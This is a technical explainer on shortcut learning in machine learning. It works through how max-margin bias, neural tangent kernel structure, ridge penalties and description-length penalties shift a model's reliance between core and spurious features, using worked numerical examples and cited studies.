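This is the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. It is also the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The two descriptions agree because the distance from the boundary to the nearest example is $1/\|w\|$ when the smallest margin is 1.

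The slope of the loss explains the result. For a large margin $m$, its size is close to $e^{-m}$, so an example with a margin of 10 counts about 7 times as much as one with a margin of 12. When the weights have doubled, the margins are 20 and 24, and the first example counts about 55 times as much. Late in training, the weights change almost entirely in response to the examples with the smallest margins, which widens those margins even though the loss has no separate term for margins or the size of the weights.

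Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. The loss after $t$ steps falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the distance from that direction falls only as $1/\log t$, so halving the distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps. Real training runs stop long before the limit, so the theorem is a better guide to the direction of training than to its final result.

The result extends beyond linear models, though less precisely. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved it for linear networks of any depth and for a broad family of losses that fall off quickly, but showed that it fails for losses with heavier tails. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) covered nonlinear networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that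 constant. For these networks, gradient descent approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for the smallest weights, but those points may not have the smallest weights overall.

Which weights count as small also depends on the optimizer. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) showed that a family of related methods favour large margins, but each method measures them by a different norm. Gradient descent uses the sum of squared weights, while updating one weight at a time uses the sum of their absolute values. Soudry and colleagues warned that Adam changes the bias, although other researchers later proved that Adam has a similar preference for large margins.

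### Counting the examples to memorize

In their 2020 paper on overparameterization, Sagawa and colleagues argued that small weights can favour a spurious feature because memorizing an example requires larger weights, and relying on that feature can leave fewer examples to memorize.

In their linear model, each input consists of a core number, a spurious number and a long list of random numbers unrelated to the label. If the list is long enough, the random parts of any two examples are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore correct its prediction on one example by adding a multiple of that example's random part to its weights, with almost no effect on its other predictions. If the random part has squared length $s$, raising the margin on that example by $c$ adds $c^2/s$ to the sum of squared weights. The total increase in this sum from memorization is thus proportional to the number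 of examples memorized.

Return to the 1,000 training examples with 20 minority examples, and suppose now that the core feature is noisy and gives the wrong label for 15% of them. A classifier based on the spurious feature has to memorize 20 examples, while one based on the core feature has to memorize 150. Suppose that either feature takes a weight of 1, that $s = 1$, and that every memorized example needs its margin raised from −1 to 1, at a cost of 4. The sums of squared weights are then:

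- spurious feature: 1 + 20 × 4 = 81
- core feature: 1 + 150 × 4 = 601

Both classifiers fit all the training data, and gradient descent favours the first. On a new minority example, the random numbers are new as well, so the memorized corrections do not help and the classifier follows the spurious feature to the wrong label. With more than 150 minority examples, or a core feature that misfits fewer than 20 examples, the core feature would be cheaper. (A real classifier can mix the two, and the core feature would also need some extra weight for examples it gets only barely right.)

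Sagawa and colleagues proved bounds of this form. Some classifier that ignores the core feature fits the data with squared weights of at most a constant plus a multiple of the number of minority examples. Every classifier that ignores the spurious feature needs at least a multiple of the total number of examples. Their main theorem then considers all classifiers, including mixtures. With enough random inputs, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, provided that:

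- minority examples make up at most 1 in 2,001 of the training data, and there are at least 100 of them
- the core feature has a noise variance of at least 1, around means of +1 and −1
- the spurious feature has almost no noise, with a variance of at most $1/(16 \log 100 n_{\text{maj}})$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples
- the random part of each input has a total variance of at most $n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$

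These conditions are extreme. The first requires at least 200,100 training examples. A core feature with a variance of 1 gives the wrong sign about 16% of the time, close to the 15% in the example above. For comparison, the theorem also covers an underparameterized model that has no random inputs and so cannot memorize anything. As the amount of data grows without limit, this model's worst-group error is below 1/4 when the minority share is exactly 1 in 2,001, the core feature has a variance of 1 and the spurious feature has no noise.

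The underparameterized model minimizes a reweighted loss, in which every group counts equally. Its advantage comes partly from that loss, so the theorem does not show that small models trained on the average loss would have the same advantage. Reweighting makes no difference for the overparameterized model, because the maximum-margin classifier must give every training example a margin of at least 1, whatever the example's weight in the loss.

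Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained with the reweighted loss. On the hair-colour task in CelebA, worst-group error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and over 60% for the widest. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on random combinations of image features, and worst-group error rose from 26.6% with 90 combinations to at least 42.4% once the model could fit all the training data. Models trained on the average loss had high worst-group error at every size.

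A test with less data gives better support for the memorization account. Discarding majority examples until all four groups are the same size removes most of the examples that a core-feature classifier would have to memorize. This left 3.4% of the CelebA training data, but an overparameterized network trained on it had a worst-group error of only 15.1%. Larger models did better on the worst group when trained on the balanced data, whereas they had done worse under reweighting. Balancing also removes the correlation, so it would help under other explanations too, but the maximum-margin argument predicts this contrast with reweighting.

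### A shortcut beside a perfect core feature

The counting argument applies only when the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, and Sagawa and colleagues acknowledged that this isn't always the case. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that small weights can favour a shortcut even when the core feature is perfect and the model is too small to fit arbitrary labels.

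Their inputs had 300 numbers. One was the label itself, so a linear model could have solved the task with a single weight. Another was a spurious feature with values of +10 and −10 that matched the label 90% of the time, and the rest were random. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. The model reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of around $10^{-9}$, but its test accuracy stayed below 40%. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the spurious feature matched the label and on about 30% of the others.

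Training favored the spurious feature here because of its large scale. As with the two bird rules compared earlier, it needs a squared weight of only 0.01, against 1 for the core feature. Memorizing $k$ minority examples with $d$ random inputs adds roughly $4k/d$ to the squared weight. With 5 minority examples and 500 random inputs, the total is about 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Correcting for the slight effect of memorization on other predictions raises this total, but it stays far below 1. Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if minority examples are rare enough, there are enough random inputs, and the spurious feature's scale is large enough. This can happen even when there are fewer inputs than training examples.

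They proposed favoring equal margins instead of large ones during training. A rule based only on a perfect core feature gives every example the same margin, while a shortcut gives majority examples larger margins than minority examples. They proved that in their linear task, with fewer inputs than examples, any classifier with equal margins on all the training data uses only the core feature.

The logistic loss always falls as the margin grows, so Puli and colleagues designed losses that stop falling. One follows the logistic loss up to a threshold and then rises. Another shrinks large margins before computing the loss, so the loss also rises once the margin passes a certain point. The other two penalize large outputs, and one of these is spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced to counter gradient starvation. On the linear task, models trained with such losses reached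 100% test accuracy.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on three standard datasets. For the middle columns, the researchers chose the training settings using validation data that identified the groups. For the last two, they had only the labels.

| Dataset | Logistic loss, groups known | Four margin losses, groups known | Logistic loss, labels only | Four margin losses, labels only |
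|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8 | 75.9–80.5 | 69.1 | 74.5–78.7 |
| CelebA | 72.8 | 79.4–82.8 | 57.5 | 70.3–76.7 |
| CivilComments | 60.1 | 67.8–69.9 | 60.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

Every margin loss beat the logistic loss on every dataset, although each result averages only two training runs and the new losses had extra settings to tune. All the networks trained with weight decay, so these experiments do not show what happens without a penalty.

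Puli and colleagues argued that learning order describes early training but does not explain why a perfect core feature fails to take over later. They also showed that their linear task violates the gradient starvation proof's assumption that different examples are nearly at right angles. Spectral decoupling still worked on the task, so its success there must have another explanation, which they attributed to more equal margins. This is a good argument against the proof as a general account, but a similar slowdown could still occur in other networks.

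### Directions that dominate the data

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that the shortcut can remain even when the margins are controlled, which suggests that the preference for large margins is not the whole cause.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In very wide networks, it stays nearly constant during training. Its eigenvectors are patterns of output across the training data, each with an eigenvalue $\kappa_i$. With a squared-error loss, the error along pattern $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta \kappa_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $t$ is the number of steps. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, its error has fallen to 1% of its starting value when the other's has fallen to 63%.

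Lim and colleagues analysed a linear network trained on clustered data, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. They showed that the directions of large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. This order resembles the one in gradient starvation but does not depend on the logistic loss.

Large clusters also keep more influence after training. For clusters at right angles to one another, the weight that the best squared-error fit gives to the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

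$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k r_k}{v + \pi_k r_k^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $r_k$ is the distance of its centre from zero and $v$ is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with shares of 0.95 and 0.05 and centres at a distance of 1. If $v = 1$, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05, a tenfold difference. If $v = 0.001$, they are 0.999 and 0.98. The imbalance in the data thus has a lasting effect only when examples vary a good deal within their clusters. This formula describes the best fit to unlimited data, so neither memorization nor early stopping can account for the difference.

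To test the role of margins, Lim and colleagues studied spectral decoupling, which adds $\frac{\lambda}{2} f(x)^2$ to the logistic loss. As $\lambda$ grows, the outputs shrink toward zero, where the logistic loss is nearly a straight line, $\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} y f$. Minimizing this line plus the penalty is the same as fitting $f$ to $y/(2\lambda)$ by squared error. The decision boundary therefore approaches that of squared-error training, which still favours the larger clusters. Lim and colleagues concluded that the preference for large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning.

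This is compatible with the proof by Puli and colleagues because the two analyses make different assumptions about the core feature. In Puli and colleagues' linear task, the core feature fits every label exactly, so a squared-error fit would use it alone and give every example the same margin. In the clustered data of Lim and colleagues, every direction is noisy and no linear rule achieves equal margins, so the best compromise depends on how common each cluster is. Natural images probably lie between these cases. A bird's shape determines the label in principle, but the features a network extracts from the pixels are imperfect. On Waterbirds, the best margin loss reached 80.5% worst-group accuracy, while last-layer retraining on balanced data had reached 92.9% in separate experiments. This gap is consistent with unequal margins being only part of the problem.

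Lim and colleagues also measured how closely labels align with the dominant directions in a pretrained ResNet-18. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the labels that a shortcut would give aligned better than the true ones. They chose these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the match between the two is unsurprising, but the alignment is a separate measurement. One limit of their theory is that the speed of learning a feature does not always predict its final influence, because a cluster centre farther from zero raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight.

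### No penalty still leaves pressure

Setting the weight penalty to zero therefore does not remove the preference for small weights. Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Rosset and colleagues that, on separable data, the classifier trained with a weight penalty approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. Gradient descent with no penalty approaches the same direction, so removing a very small penalty from such a problem changes almost nothing about which features the final classifier uses.

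In the clustered data, ordinary variation in the inputs also limits the weights on the features of small groups, even without a penalty. This is because the variance $v$ appears in the formula for $|w_k|$ where the penalty strength would appear in ridge regression. An explicit penalty adds to these effects, although a strong one helped the worst group when Sagawa and colleagues combined it with the reweighted loss.

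## How a growing weight penalty shifts reliance in linear regression

In linear regression, we can calculate exactly how a weight penalty changes a model's reliance on a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) shows that without a penalty, and with enough data, reliance on the spurious feature averages zero. As the penalty grows, reliance first rises, then falls because the penalty shrinks all of the model's outputs. The penalty with the best ordinary test error lies in the range where reliance is still rising. These results measure reliance in absolute terms. Relative to the core feature, reliance on the spurious feature can keep growing after absolute reliance starts to fall.

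### Swapping the core feature

In the model, each input has a core part $x$ and a spurious part $s$, each a list of $d$ numbers. The label $y$ is a weighted sum of the core numbers plus random noise. The spurious part does not affect the label, but it is correlated with the core part and therefore with the label.

To measure reliance, Bombari and Mondelli replace the core part of an example with one from an unrelated example, $\tilde{x}$, and keep the spurious part. For instance, they might put a truck in place of a boat but leave the water around it. They then compare the model's output with the label of the original image:

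$$\mathcal{C} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}, s),\, y\big).$$

The truck carries no information about the boat, so any remaining correlation between the output and the original label must come from the background. A model that ignores the background has $\mathcal{C} = 0$. For a linear model with a single scalar spurious feature, $\mathcal{C}$ is the weight on that feature times its covariance with the label.

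If outputs and labels both have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, this measure, $\mathcal{C}$, implies a mean squared error of at least $2 - 2\sqrt{1-\mathcal{C}^2}$ on data where the core and spurious parts are independent. For example, a $\mathcal{C}$ of 0.6 implies an error of at least 0.4. The bound no longer applies under a strong penalty, which makes the outputs much smaller than the labels.

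### From no penalty to a strong one

With no penalty and at least as many examples as inputs, least squares recovers the true weights plus an error that comes only from the label noise. The true weights on the spurious part are zero, and the noise is as likely to push their estimates up as down, so $\mathcal{C}$ is exactly zero when averaged over the noise. $\mathcal{C}$ can be nonzero for a particular training set, but if the number of examples grows faster than the number of inputs, its magnitude is at most of order $\log d/\sqrt{d}$ with high probability.

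With a penalty, the weights no longer split into the truth plus noise. For Gaussian inputs, and a number of examples $n$ proportional to the number of inputs, Bombari and Mondelli proved that $\mathcal{C}$ is close to

$$\mathcal{C}_\Sigma(\lambda) = \theta^{*\top}\Sigma\,(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1} P\,\Sigma\,\theta^*,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\theta^*$ is the vector of true weights and $P$ keeps only the spurious coordinates. The number $\tau$ is an effective penalty, defined by

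$$1 - \frac{\lambda}{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big[(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\big].$$

$\tau$ is larger than $\lambda$ because limited data acts like extra regularization. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, $\tau$ is at most 1.67 times $\lambda$, and with unlimited data the two are equal.

Upper bounds on $\mathcal{C}_\Sigma$ explain why reliance rises and then falls as the penalty $\tau$ grows. One bound is proportional to $\tau$, so reliance must be small when the penalty is small. Another is proportional to $1/\tau$, so reliance must also approach zero as the penalty becomes very large. A third bound, which doesn't depend on the penalty, is the strength of the covariance between the core and spurious parts, so if they are uncorrelated, the model has no spurious correlation to learn.

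### The penalty with the best test error

A small penalty reduces the effect of label noise on the weights, and this benefit grows in proportion to $\lambda$. The penalty also shrinks the weights away from their true values, but the resulting error grows only with $\lambda^2$. A small enough penalty therefore lowers error on new data from the same source. Reliance on the spurious feature also grows in proportion to $\lambda$ at first, so the same small penalty that lowers test error makes $\mathcal{C}$ positive.

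Bombari and Mondelli proved that $\mathcal{C}_\Sigma$ is still increasing at the penalty with the lowest test error. Besides Gaussian inputs and a linear label with some noise, the proof assumes that:

- the core numbers are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance
- there are at least four training examples per input, and more if the inputs hardly vary in some direction or the labels are very noisy

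Their simulations suggest that the second condition is stricter than necessary. With 800 inputs and only 1,000 or 2,000 examples, increasing the penalty around 0.1 lowered test error and raised $\mathcal{C}$, which kept rising until the penalty reached about 1. They saw the same pattern on a version of MNIST with only zeros and ones, where a digit's colour was correlated with its shape, and $\mathcal{C}$ rose until the penalty reached about 10.

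A designer who chooses $\lambda$ to minimize error on held-out data from the training source will thus choose a value that makes the model use the spurious feature. Once the penalty has shrunk the core weights, they no longer account for the whole label. The spurious feature can make up part of the difference, and so reduce held-out error, as long as its correlation with the label holds.

When the correlation breaks, a small penalty can still lower the error on the changed data, even as $\mathcal{C}$ rises, because it reduces noise. The best penalty is therefore not necessarily zero. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, studied ridge regression when the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not. They proved that the best penalty is never negative when there are more examples than inputs.

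### A calculation with two features

The next example applies the formula to the simplest possible case. The numbers come from a direct calculation and are not among the results of Bombari and Mondelli. Suppose that the core feature has variance 1, the spurious feature has a standard deviation of 3, their correlation is 0.9, and the label equals the core feature. With unlimited data, the weights are

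$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\,\theta^*, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2.7 \\ 2.7 & 9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta^* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying out gives

$$w_x = \frac{1.71 + \lambda}{1.71 + 10\lambda + \lambda^2}, \qquad w_s = \frac{2.7\,\lambda}{1.71 + 10\lambda + \lambda^2}.$$

The number 1.71 is the variance left in the spurious feature once the core feature is known. The spurious feature's covariance with the label is 2.7, so $\mathcal{C} = 2.7\,w_s$.

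Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation gives the typical size of that feature's contribution to the output. The ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution measures the model's relative reliance on the spurious feature.

| $\lambda$ | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Spurious ÷ core | $\mathcal{C}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
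| 1 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.40 | 6.9 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.074 | 8.0 | 0.07 |

$\mathcal{C}$ peaks at $\lambda = \sqrt{1.71} \approx 1.3$ and then falls, but the ratio of the spurious feature's contribution to the core feature's never falls. At $\lambda = 10$, the spurious feature contributes almost seven times as much as the core feature, even though $\mathcal{C}$ is well below its peak.

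The spurious feature gains influence at first because the two features usually rise and fall together. The data have a variance of 9.83 along one direction in feature space and only 0.17 along the perpendicular direction. Ridge regression multiplies the true rule's component along a direction of variance $v$ by $v/(v+\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 1$, it keeps 91% of the component along the first direction but only 15% of the component along the second. The second direction mostly determines how well the rule can tell the core feature from the spurious one, and it holds over nine-tenths of the true rule's squared weight. The penalty removes most of this component, leaving a rule that mainly follows the variation the two features share.

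At $\lambda = 1$, this rule has a mean squared error of 0.12 on data like the training data. If the two features become independent, the error rises to 1.03, slightly worse than always predicting zero. The spurious feature does help on the original data, where using the core feature alone with its shrunken weight of 0.21 would give an error of 0.62.

### Why the two measures part

For a general correlation $\rho$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the spurious feature, the ratio is

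$$\frac{\sigma w_s}{w_x} = \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2\lambda}{\sigma^2(1-\rho^2) + \lambda}.$$

The ratio of the two weights rises toward a limit of $\rho\sigma^2$, which is 8.1 in the example. When $\lambda$ is very large, the penalty outweighs the covariance matrix, and each weight is close to the covariance of its feature with the label, divided by $\lambda$. Both weights then shrink at the same rate, so their ratio levels off while $\mathcal{C}$, which depends on the absolute size of the spurious weight, goes to zero.

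The first step of gradient descent from zero weights also moves each weight in proportion to its feature's covariance with the label. A very strong penalty therefore has a similar effect to stopping training almost immediately.

Which measure matters depends on how people use the output. If the output is a predicted quantity, such as a price, $\mathcal{C}$ is informative because a tiny output can't contain a large spurious error, though the prediction may still be useless. If only the sign or ranking of the outputs matters, as in classification, the ratio is more informative because shrinking all outputs by the same factor changes neither.

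For example, suppose the core feature is always +1 or −1, the spurious feature is always +3 or −3, and their signs agree in 95% of examples, as bird and background do in Waterbirds. Their variances and correlation are the same as before, so the weights are too. On a minority example with a core value of +1 and a spurious value of −3, the output is the core contribution minus the spurious one. The output has the wrong sign once the ratio of the spurious contribution to the core one exceeds 1, at a penalty of about 0.24. The output is −0.34 at $\lambda = 10$ and −0.06 at $\lambda = 100$. The classifier still gets every minority example wrong at $\lambda = 100$, even though $\mathcal{C}$ is nearly zero.

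### When the spurious feature is the small one

If the spurious feature instead has a standard deviation of 1/3 and everything else stays the same, the ratio approaches $0.9 \times 1/9 = 0.1$ as $\lambda$ grows. It is 0.083 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.098 at $\lambda = 1$, and no penalty raises it above 0.1. $\mathcal{C}$ never exceeds 0.065. The feature is as strongly correlated with the label as before, but using it requires a large weight, which the penalty discourages. With a correlation of 0.9, the spurious contribution can exceed the core contribution only if the spurious feature's standard deviation is above about 1.05.

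Even here the penalty increases reliance a little, because with unlimited data and no penalty, reliance is exactly zero. With limited data, the penalty can reduce reliance. Suppose there are 100 training examples with the same variances and correlation as above, and label noise with variance 1. With no penalty, noise alone gives the small feature a contribution of about 0.23 in a typical training set, positive or negative. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty introduces an average contribution of about 0.07 but reduces the typical variation from noise to about 0.04, so it removes more reliance than it adds.

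Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied this effect in linear probes, which are linear models that researchers fit to a network's internal activations to read off some quantity. They analysed the activations along uncorrelated directions, where the weight on each direction is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}.$$

In a finite sample, even an irrelevant direction has some accidental covariance with the target. With no penalty, the weight along that direction is this covariance divided by the direction's variance, so a tiny variance produces a large weight. A penalty adds to the denominator and keeps it from getting too small. (If the loss sums the squared errors instead of averaging them, its $\lambda/n$ corresponds to $\lambda$ here.)

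One of their tests used Llama-2-7B, an older language model, and the birth years of 8,000 people. They took the activations for one person, replaced the component along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved toward the second person's. With an unpenalized probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. With the best penalty it fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direction trained specifically for this test. Stronger penalties raised the error again.

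Although the unpenalized probe fitted the birth years much better, with an error of 0.07 against 0.25, its good fit did not show that it had found a direction the model uses. This study uses "spurious" in a slightly different sense, to describe a direction the network does not use rather than a correlation that fails in new data. The result still shows that a penalty can reduce reliance on misleading directions when they have little variance.

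### Ease as the largest eigenvalue

Real backgrounds consist of many pixels, so a single standard deviation cannot describe them. Bombari and Mondelli measure how easy a spurious feature is by the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix, which is the feature's variance along the direction in which it varies most. If the sea is blue in most pictures of boats, the background pixels tend to change together, and a few directions account for much of their variance. A small weight along such a direction has a large effect on the output, just as it does for the feature with a standard deviation of 3. One of their upper bounds on $\mathcal{C}$ increases with this eigenvalue and decreases with the smallest eigenvalue of the spurious feature's conditional covariance. The conditional covariance describes how much the spurious feature still varies once the core feature is known.

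In simulations with $\lambda = 1$, $\mathcal{C}$ rose as the largest eigenvalue increased. The conditional variance was fixed at 0.5, so the correlation between the core and spurious features along that direction also rose, from about 0.95 at an eigenvalue of 5 to 0.98 at 15. The two-feature example separates the effect of feature size from that of correlation. The correlation stays at 0.9, and at $\lambda = 1$ the value of $\mathcal{C}$ is 0.57 for the large spurious feature and 0.04 for the small one.

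They also tested the idea on 10,000 images of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, treating the central 22 by 22 pixels as the core feature and the border as the spurious one. To make the border harder to use, they added random noise to its pixels. This partly whitened the border, meaning that it spread the variance more evenly over all directions. They divided the largest eigenvalue by the total variance so that the pattern's overall size would not affect the comparison. To compute $\mathcal{C}$, they combined the centres of some test images with the borders of others.

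More whitening lowered $\mathcal{C}$, as the theory predicts, and raised ordinary test error, because the model could no longer use the background as effectively. This supports the account on real images, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ease, because random noise also weakens the correlation between the border and the label, which would lower $\mathcal{C}$ by itself.

Whitening all the inputs together, by contrast, would give every direction in the two-feature example a variance of 1. The penalty would then shrink the whole true rule by the same factor, $1/(1+\lambda)$, and the weight on the spurious feature would stay at zero at every penalty. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) includes a related result for models with fewer features than training examples. In its simulations with 0.8 features per example, the fitted weights on whitened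 features matched a solution that uses only the core feature.

### A penalty that is already there

A zero penalty no longer gives zero reliance when the model is overparameterized. Bombari and Mondelli analysed a random-features model, a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and fixed. Training adjusts only the $p$ weights on the hidden units' outputs. With no penalty, many choices of these weights fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent from zero finds the choice with the smallest norm.

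They proved that if the hidden layer is wide enough, this model makes nearly the same predictions as ordinary linear regression with the penalty

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda.$$

Here $2d$ is the number of inputs, $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of the activation function and $\tilde\mu$ measures the rest. The first term stays positive when $\lambda = 0$.

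The nonlinear part of the activation acts like an added ridge penalty. When the similarity between two training examples is computed across the many random hidden units, the contributions from the nonlinear part nearly cancel if the examples are different but add up if an example is compared with itself. This has the same effect as adding a constant to the diagonal of the matrix of similarities between examples, as a ridge penalty does. The model can use the nonlinear part to fit each training label individually, but that part has almost no effect on predictions for new inputs.

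The first term does not contain $p$, so widening an already wide layer does not increase this built-in penalty. More training examples reduce it. The proof requires the width to grow faster than the number of examples, by more than a logarithmic factor, and the activation function to be odd and nonlinear with a nonzero linear part. Unlike the regression results, it does not require the label to be a linear function of the inputs.

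A simulation with 800 inputs, 2,000 examples and 20,000 hidden units agreed with the theory. The built-in penalty was about 0.05 with the tanh activation, and $\mathcal{C}$ was clearly positive at $\lambda = 0$. With an almost linear activation, the penalty was about 0.005 and $\mathcal{C}$ was close to zero.

If a model has more regularization built in than the task needs, a negative penalty could in principle cancel some of it. Patil and colleagues proved that when there are more input features than examples, the best ridge penalty on shifted data can be negative. On MNIST, the best penalty was 1.03 with all digits in the test data and −0.48 with three removed. These results show only that the best penalty can change sign when the distribution changes, because the shifts they studied differ from breaking a spurious correlation.

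### A check on trained networks

Bombari and Mondelli also trained both layers of a network with 300 ReLU units on the coloured zeros and ones and on the boats and trucks. They used squared error and varied the weight penalty. At strong penalties, $\mathcal{C}$ fell much as it had in linear regression. With almost no penalty, it remained substantial, as it had in the random-features model but not in linear regression. Networks trained on all ten digits, with odd and even digits in different colours, gave similar results.

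Another test applied different image distortions to boats and trucks, with a correlation of 0.95 between distortion and label. In a network with 1,000 hidden units, $\mathcal{C}$ rose slightly as the penalty first increased, then fell. The rise was much smaller than in linear regression because reliance was already high with no penalty.

These experiments broadly match the theory but do not show that the built-in penalty is the cause. The equivalence with ridge regression assumes a fixed first layer, but these networks trained theirs. Training also stopped after 1,000 passes through the data, and stopping early has an effect similar to a penalty, so some of the reliance at $\lambda = 0$ may come from unfinished training. Because $\mathcal{C}$ is an absolute measure, its decline at strong penalties does not show that the networks came to rely more on the digit than on its colour, or more on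 the vehicle than on its background.

### What linear models leave out

Without a penalty, reliance on the spurious feature is zero only if the core feature is linearly related to the label. If the label instead depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, neither input predicts it alone, and a linear model can't use them. Least squares then relies on any spurious feature that predicts the label by itself, at every penalty including zero. Lowering the penalty can restore reliance on a core feature only if the model can represent that feature.

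Random-features models are more flexible, but they can't adapt their hidden units to the task. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) used a related model to study the difference in error between groups. They found that one penalty strength may be best for keeping a shared model from widening that difference. They caution that the mechanisms could differ in nonlinear networks, citing a proof that random-features models often cannot learn even a single ReLU unit.

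In the regression model, the core feature is available from the start, and the penalty only changes how much weight it gets. A network can construct new features during training, so the penalty and the shortcut may also affect whether the core feature forms at all. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, for example, the shortcut suppresses a same-sign core feature.

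The regression results also assume more examples than input variables and a loss that counts every example equally. They therefore don't capture how a penalty also makes minority examples harder to memorize.

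## How a description-length penalty chooses between features

A penalty on the number of bits needed to describe a model can bring back a shortcut or prevent one, depending on the amount of training data. With little data, a shortcut accounts for the labels in the fewest bits. With more data, a rule based on the core feature takes the fewest bits, and with still more, a complicated rule that again depends on unreliable features can replace it. Strengthening the penalty has the same effect on this choice as removing data. The number of bits a rule needs also depends on what the model has already learned, so pretraining can change which features take few bits to use.

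### Paying for the model and for its errors

Marty and colleagues treat learning as sending a message. A sender and a receiver both have the training images, but only the sender has the labels. The sender first describes a model that predicts labels from images, then sends the extra information the receiver needs to recover the exact labels. If the model assigns the true label a probability $q$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 q$ bits. This is 0.07 bits when the probability is 95%, 1 bit when it is 50%, and 4.3 bits when it is 5%.

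This scheme is called a two-part code. Some of the cost is unavoidable if the labels are partly random, and it is the same for every model. Without it, the expected cost of using model $p$ on $N$ training examples is

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits that describe the model and $D(p)$ is the average number of excess bits per label, compared with a perfect predictor. The ideal learner in this theory picks the model with the lowest total.

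In Waterbirds, a background rule that is right 95% of the time and assigns 95% probability to each prediction needs about 0.29 bits to encode each label, or about 1,370 bits for the 4,795 training images. If the bird's shape determined every label, a shape rule would need no bits for the labels, so it would give a shorter total message as long as its description was less than about 1,370 bits longer than the background rule's.

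Marty and colleagues assume that the data come from several environments, in which the same spurious feature can go with different labels. They compare three models:

- The shortcut model uses a simple spurious feature and the label that most often goes with it across the environments.
- The robust model uses only core features, which takes more bits to describe but works in every environment.
- The third model also looks for clues to the environment, and uses them to decide what the spurious feature means there. For example, it might recognize which camera took a photograph and have learned that this camera's pictures of water mostly show landbirds.

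They call the third model Bayes-optimal because it uses all the available information, and it predicts best as long as the environments stay the same. Like the shortcut, it can fail in a new environment. A more complex model is therefore not always more robust, and a preference for simplicity can help by ruling out the third model.

### What a stronger penalty does

Marty and colleagues did not vary the strength of the penalty, but their formula implies what would happen. Suppose each bit of model description costs $\beta$ times as much as a bit of label correction. The total becomes

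$$\beta L(p) + N \cdot D(p) = \beta\left[L(p) + \frac{N}{\beta} D(p)\right].$$

The factor outside the brackets is the same for every model, so it does not affect which model has the lowest total. Multiplying the model's description length by $\beta$ therefore leads to the same choice as dividing the number of examples by $\beta$.

The table applies this to three invented models, with all totals in bits.

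| Model | Description | Excess per label | N = 10,000, β = 1 | N = 10,000, β = 5 | N = 100,000, β = 1 | N = 100,000, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.3 | 3,100 | 3,500 | 30,100 | 30,500 |
| Robust | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,500 | 5,500 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Complex | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |

At $\beta = 1$, the robust model overtakes the shortcut at $N = 900/0.25 = 3{,}600$ examples, where its saving of 0.25 bits per label adds up to the 900 extra bits needed to describe it. The complex model overtakes the robust one at $4{,}000/0.05 = 80{,}000$ examples. With $\beta = 5$, these thresholds rise to 18,000 and 400,000. The stronger penalty therefore makes the learner choose the shortcut over the robust model at $N = 10{,}000$, but at $N = 100{,}000$ it makes the learner choose the robust model over the complex one.

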